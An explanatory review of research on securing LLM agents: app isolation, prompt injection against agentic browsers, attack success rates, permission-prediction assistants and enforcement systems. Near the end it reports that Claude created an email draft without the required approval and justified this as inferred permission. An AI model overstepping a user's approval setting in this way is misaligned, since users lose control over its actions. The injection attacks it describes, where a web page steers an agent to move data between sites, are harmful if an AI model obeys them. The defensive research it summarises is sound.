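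ACE stopped all three new attacks, and no attacker's app ran in the 1,054 InjecAgent cases. Li and colleagues also report that it withstood a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench. These results are stronger evidence than a count of warnings because ACE's success did not depend on a user saying no.

This protection makes ACE less flexible. Its program can contain loops and conditions, but an app's reply cannot lead to a step that the planner didn't foresee. That rules out much of what people want from an assistant, such as reading an email and carrying out any reasonable requests in it. ACE also handles one request at a time, with no follow-up questions. Users have to label the sensitivity of their requests and data, and a missing label can allow a leak.

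ACE also loses some usefulness. Depending on the model, it chose and ran a suitable app in 60% to 85% of the InjecAgent cases. On the collaboration test previously used to evaluate IsolateGPT, ACE got 67% to 86% of final answers right, while IsolateGPT got 95%. ACE was faster, taking 15 to 28 seconds per query instead of 49. The two systems used different models, so the differences in accuracy and speed may not be due to their designs alone.

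### Browsers with agents inside

In 2026, researchers found the same weakness in web browsers, the products that had done most to develop isolation. An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not the agent, which can read a page from a bank, keep the text in its context window and then type some of it into a different site.

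Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) examined seven of these browsers in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. Franziska Roesner also helped design IsolateGPT. The browsers differed widely in what they let the agent reach. In the least restrictive ones, a successful prompt injection could let a website use the agent to get around the same-origin policy. According to the University of Washington, four of the seven created such openings, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one of them.

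Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, tested five browsers and six models, mostly on artificial web pages, and found that data crossed between sites both with and without an attack. It can happen without an attack when, for example, a page displays part of another site in a frame and the user asks the agent to write a summary of the page in a text box. The agent may include the other site's content, which the first site can then read.

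Their remedy, SOPGuard, labels data with the site it came from and keeps the label when the model rewrites the data. If the agent is about to enter labelled data into a different site, SOPGuard pauses for the user's approval. In their tests, it reduced violations, meaning transfers between sites without that approval, to zero. It added 2% to 6% to the running time, far less than IsolateGPT. Neither system gives much protection to a user who approves everything.

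The security company Trail of Bits independently reached a similar diagnosis. Its *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends extending the same-origin policy to AI agents. The company did not name the products it tested, because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure.

### What the industry now advises

In June 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which supports much of Iqbal's argument. The guidance recommends sandboxes, least privilege and fixed controls outside the model's reasoning, and advises that agent security "should not rely on detection alone". One option it describes for riskier uses is to deny an agent access to at least one of private data, untrusted content and external communication.

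This guidance is less specific than IsolateGPT. A sandbox around a whole agent limits the damage the agent can do, but two apps inside it may still share a context window. The guidance also warns that people may click through approval requests, which would create an "illusion of oversight". That objection also applies to IsolateGPT, because its protection against data theft depends on those requests.

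Academic opinion has moved in the same direction. In *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) survey a large body of research and trace prompt injection, tool misuse and poisoned memory to a common cause, the loss of isolation at some boundary. They find that recent designs increasingly enforce those boundaries in the system's structure instead of relying on prompts.

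### Whether better models reduce the need

Models have become much harder to fool since Wu and colleagues ran their tests on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Anthropic said in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 that the model's biggest gain in agent safety over Opus 4.8 was in resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

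The progress is real, but comparisons between developers are unreliable. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, while Anthropic reported the success rate of an attacker who adapted to the model. For Opus 4.8 in the browser, that rate was 31.5% before Anthropic's additional safeguards. The 129 scenarios were also not a random sample of real attacks, and even if they had been, a result of zero would be consistent with a true rate of about 2%.

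Attacks that rarely work become more likely to succeed when attackers can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that a strong attack succeeded against that earlier model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Opus 5 does far better, but someone who plants text on a popular web page gets a new attempt with every visitor's agent. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

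Better models weaken the case for IsolateGPT's constant dialogs. If an attack gets past the model once in fifty tries instead of once in five, four approvals for an attachment are hard to justify, and a platform could ask only about money, medical records and other serious matters. The case for separating apps holds up better, because separation also limits the damage from attacks that succeed.

A prompt injection score also does not measure accidental leaks. The heart patient's medical history reached the travel app on VanillaGPT without any attack. A more capable model might well have left out the surgery, but a test of resistance to malicious instructions would not measure that.

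## Deciding what data an app may use

Even a well-isolated travel app needs some personal data to book anything. Isolation lets the platform stop that data, but someone still has to decide what may pass. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that users can't have meaningful control over agents without permissions, but that the rules phones use to decide what an app may use don't suit agents. The team includes Iqbal, Kohno, Roesner and Zhang, and the paper appeared at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

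### Why phone permissions do not suit agents

An agent booking a flight might take the dates and destination from the user's request and the user's name and date of birth from its memory, then ask only for a credit card. A malicious or badly written booking app might also request a passport number, even for a domestic flight. The user may also have preferences that cannot be inferred from the task, such as typing in the departure city instead of letting the agent read the phone's location.

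With install-time permission, the user approves an app's access when adding the app. This assumes that the developer can list the necessary data in advance. An agent chooses which apps and data to use during the task, so often nobody can write a complete list beforehand. Wu and colleagues still see a use for install-time permission when a user connects an account through OAuth.

With runtime permission, an app requests access when it needs it, as when a map app asks for the user's location. Phones mostly use this method, which works because a phone app needs only a few sensitive resources. But booking one flight through an LLM could require four or five approvals. Emailing an attachment with IsolateGPT, an earlier system, required at least four.

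In 2023, Iqbal and his co-authors suggested that LLM platforms adopt a permission model like a phone's. Two years later, Wu and colleagues write that permission management "needs to be designed anew for AI agents". This departs from the researchers' approach to app review and isolation, which was mostly to apply known defences to a new kind of system. They keep the old principle that users should control access, but replace the mechanism with an assistant that observes what a user allows and then answers later requests itself.

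Researchers had already tried predicting permissions for phones, smart homes and older voice assistants, but with short, fixed lists of data types. Some notable systems for voice assistants covered only 15 types, but an agent keeps encountering types of data that nobody anticipated.

### What people chose to share

To find out how people make these decisions, the researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States through Prolific, a site that supplies paid research participants. Participants imagined they were training a futuristic personal assistant. The scenarios covered 21 apps in eight domains, including travel, health and finance. Each person answered 20 permission questions. For each item, they could choose to always share it, share it but be asked next time, refuse but be asked next time, or never share it.

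In five of the 20 questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need. Every question came with a warning that the agent or its apps might collect too much. The study also began with privacy questions, which tend to make people more careful.

People still shared too much far more often than too little. Nine in ten gave unnecessary permissions on at least 15.4% of the requests they saw, and nobody chose appropriately every time. They were more careful with plainly sensitive data. About 46% of decisions on Social Security numbers withheld a number the task required, while 89% of decisions on workspace names (which identify a team's account on services such as Slack) shared one unnecessarily. The researchers themselves listed what data each app needed, so "too little" includes people who would knowingly give up a service to keep a number private.

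Before deciding on permissions, participants had also picked out the data they thought some tasks required. They shared unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they thought it was necessary, and about 38% of the time when they recognised that it wasn't. The first figure suggests that people have trouble judging what an app needs. The second could reflect indifference, or trust in the agent.

Participants chose "always share" in 55.6% of entertainment decisions but only 22.2% of finance decisions. Their choices also varied widely within domains. In travel, they chose it 44% of the time for a calendar and 18% for a cloud drive, which in these scenarios held documents such as passport scans. A single setting for all travel apps would therefore be too coarse.

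Individuals were fairly consistent, which makes prediction plausible. For 46% of participants, the rate of sharing varied little from one domain to another. About 70% of pairs who saw the same requests also had similar preferences for at least 60% of the data types. This is modest evidence that participants resembled each other, since two people who share most things will often agree by chance. No real data was at stake, so people may behave differently when an app asks for their own passport.

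### How the assistant predicts a decision

The assistant combines two methods. One prompts a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, with the user's past decisions and a short description of the user, including age group, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. Each past decision includes the original request, the app, the type of data and the answer. For a new request, the model predicts "allow" or "deny" and gives a confidence level. It learns from the examples in its prompt, without retraining, so it can make predictions about new types of data.

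The other method is collaborative filtering, which online services use to recommend things that similar customers liked. It starts with a table with a row for each user and a column for each request (a type of data in a particular context). Most cells are empty because nobody answers every question. To fill them, a program called LightGCN represents each user and each request as a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages the lists of users and requests that past answers connect, so people who answered alike end up with similar lists. To predict an answer, it multiplies a user's list by a request's list, number by number, and adds up the results. A total above a set threshold counts as permission.

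The researchers then add the second method's predictions to the language model's prompt as further examples. One such prediction might be that this user would refuse to give a tax app a Social Security number. The researchers include only confident predictions, which cover 35% of requests, because accuracy fell when they included every prediction.

### What the accuracy figures cover

Wu and colleagues tested the assistant on 7,563 decisions from 181 participants, hiding a fifth of the questions at a time and predicting the answers from the rest. It was right 85.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the language model alone (84.4%) or collaborative filtering alone (83.3%). A user's own history made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 66.9% without any history and 77.7% with decisions from one to four earlier queries.

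A program that always allowed sharing would have scored higher than the assistant's 66.9%, because participants had allowed sharing in 69% of these decisions. Such a program would be useless for privacy, and the assistant did catch about 69% of refusals even without history. But the result gives little reason to let the assistant decide for a new user.

The 94.4% figure for high-confidence predictions covers only 25.9% of the decisions. The user would have to make the other three-quarters. The test also used only "always" and "never" answers, which made up about 45% of participants' choices on average. In the rest, participants had asked the assistant to check with them next time. High-confidence predictions may therefore cover much less than a quarter of all requests in a normal day.

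If the assistant decides everything, it wrongly allows 15.2% of what users had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319 refusals. In the social domain, it wrongly allowed 23.3%. It was right every time about hobbies but only 59% of the time about payment details, mostly because it blocked sharing that the user would have permitted. Such mistakes are safer than wrongly allowing sharing, but they would leave the agent unable to pay for the flight without asking. For one participant, who shared freely in some domains and refused in others, the assistant did no better than chance.

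The researchers present the assistant as a proof of concept. They leave its secure deployment to later work, along with the interface people would use to correct it or withdraw a permission. They also acknowledge that preferences change, for instance when someone stops trusting a company.

### Whether users' choices are the right thing to learn

Accuracy in this test measures whether the assistant agreed with the user, not whether the app needed the data. If a user always shares a workspace name that the app doesn't need, the assistant will learn to share it too, without giving the user another chance to notice the mistake. Wu and colleagues say that most of their analyses leave out the deliberately unnecessary data. If the accuracy test is one of these, its results provide little evidence of how the assistant would handle apps that collect more data than they need, such as the GPT Actions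 that collected passwords.

Learning from users is still worthwhile because people object to sharing some data even when a task requires it, and a system that considered only necessity would override them. Participants also noticed some of the agent's errors. The proportion who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% on questions without unnecessary data to 25.6% on questions that included it. But the people behind the 78% figure had misjudged what the task required, so copying their choices preserves a misunderstanding more than it respects a preference. An assistant could reduce the problem by checking whether the task needs an item before predicting whether the user would share it, although apps' vague descriptions would make that check unreliable too.

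The assistant's permission predictions can also be wrong. The researchers keep the assistant out of reach of the agent's own model, which limits what a prompt injection can do, but the assistant still relies on a language model to interpret requests. If it wrongly grants a permission, an attacker could exploit that without compromising the assistant.

### Enforcing explicit rules

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) takes the opposite approach and enforces permissions that somebody has already set. Each app arranges its data as a tree. A calendar's tree, for example, might divide into years, months and days. A permission combines a branch of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026. When the agent calls an app, a function supplied by the app's developer works out which permissions the call requires. AC4A blocks the call unless the user has granted all the access it requires.

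AC4A's main demonstration also involves booking a flight. The user let the agent read the calendar for June, and AC4A stopped it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights on Expedia but could not book flight DL 1847 until the user gave permission for that flight. AC4A then blocked the agent again when it tried to read the credit card. The same permissions worked in a browser, where AC4A covered the forbidden parts of a page before the agent saw them.

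The agent could not exceed the rules in this demonstration, but the user had to step in several times for one trip, which Wu and colleagues want to avoid. AC4A also has a mode called YOLO, in which a language model infers permissions and grants them automatically. Sharma and Grossman say this mode "is not secure at all" beyond keeping a log.

AC4A also depends on apps describing their own data accurately. If a calendar app reports that a call reads only January when it also reads half of February, AC4A will enforce the wrong limit. That's a serious weakness on a platform where apps may give false descriptions on purpose. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the biggest practical problem, and they leave open which permissions a user should grant.

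*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes GAAP, a system that requires fewer decisions from the user. Each permission lets one recipient have one item of data, and GAAP saves the user's decision for later tasks. It also tracks where data has gone. If a user lets an airline have a passport number and later asks the agent to email the check-in confirmation to a friend, GAAP detects that the confirmation may contain the passport number and checks whether the friend may have that number.

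In its designers' tests, GAAP blocked every attack that tried to disclose private data, and reduced the rate of completed tasks by up to 10%. It relies on accurate public descriptions of who receives the data in each type of call. Users must also keep private details out of their prompts, which many people will forget to do. Stanley and colleagues say that GAAP could work with systems that predict what users want. This looks like a better role for the prediction model than deciding alone. It could suggest a rule, and conventional software could enforce it once the user agreed, although enforcement would not correct a bad rule.

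People may not want to write firm rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions. One group approved or refused each action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the others to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or accessing private information.

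The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for those who judged every action and 54% for those who had a model's help. The difference between the rule-writers and the group with a model's help was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Some of those actions may have been welcome, since all 31 rule-writers who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. It's harder to explain why only ten of the 35 rule-writers chose "never" for private information.

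This was a short simulation with very broad categories, so more precise rules might do better. It supports Wu and colleagues in one respect, because people seem to prefer deciding case by case. But an assistant that learned from these approvals would learn to approve excessive requests for data.

Kohno and Roesner have since worked with other colleagues to build six permission assistants and test them with simulated users (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Janus*, 2026). Input from the user could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from AI could reduce the effort involved, but no design was best in every situation.

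### What commercial agents offer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. They identified three common aims: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on an AI's judgement. No proposal fully achieved all three. They credit the prediction model with reducing the user's work but list no enforcement mechanism for it. They do not count AC4A's enforcement as independent of AI judgement, because apps supply part of it and could use AI in that part. Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

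They also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude Cowork, which works with files on the user's computer, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| Agent | Control offered to the user | Problem or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chat | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Claude sometimes acted without the required approval |
| Claude Cowork | Approval for access to files | Old sessions kept their access, with no way to withdraw it in the app |
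| ChatGPT chat | Approval of every action that needs permission | No way to approve actions in advance |
| ChatGPT agent mode | No permission settings for its remote browser | The agent could open Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approval by default, with optional review by a model | Model review covered every tool in the session |

Claude's behaviour is the most troubling. With "Needs approval" selected, it created an email draft without asking, then explained that it had inferred permission from the user's request. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but a user who has selected that setting would reasonably expect to be asked first.

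Since then, at least one vendor has moved further from asking users for permission. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, most plans for its coding agent now start in a mode where a model reviews actions in place of the user. Users had approved 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that automatic review did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic blames repeated prompts for "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention.

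An approval rate of 97% fits that explanation, but the rate would also be high if nearly all the commands were harmless, as Anthropic says most probably were. The figure comes from programmers running commands, so it is weak evidence of how people respond when a travel app requests their passport number. Michael and Roesner object that automatic reviewers often give users little or no control over how the reviewers decide. The assistant that Wu and colleagues propose would at least base its decisions on each user's own choices, but none of the five agents in the survey offered anything like it.
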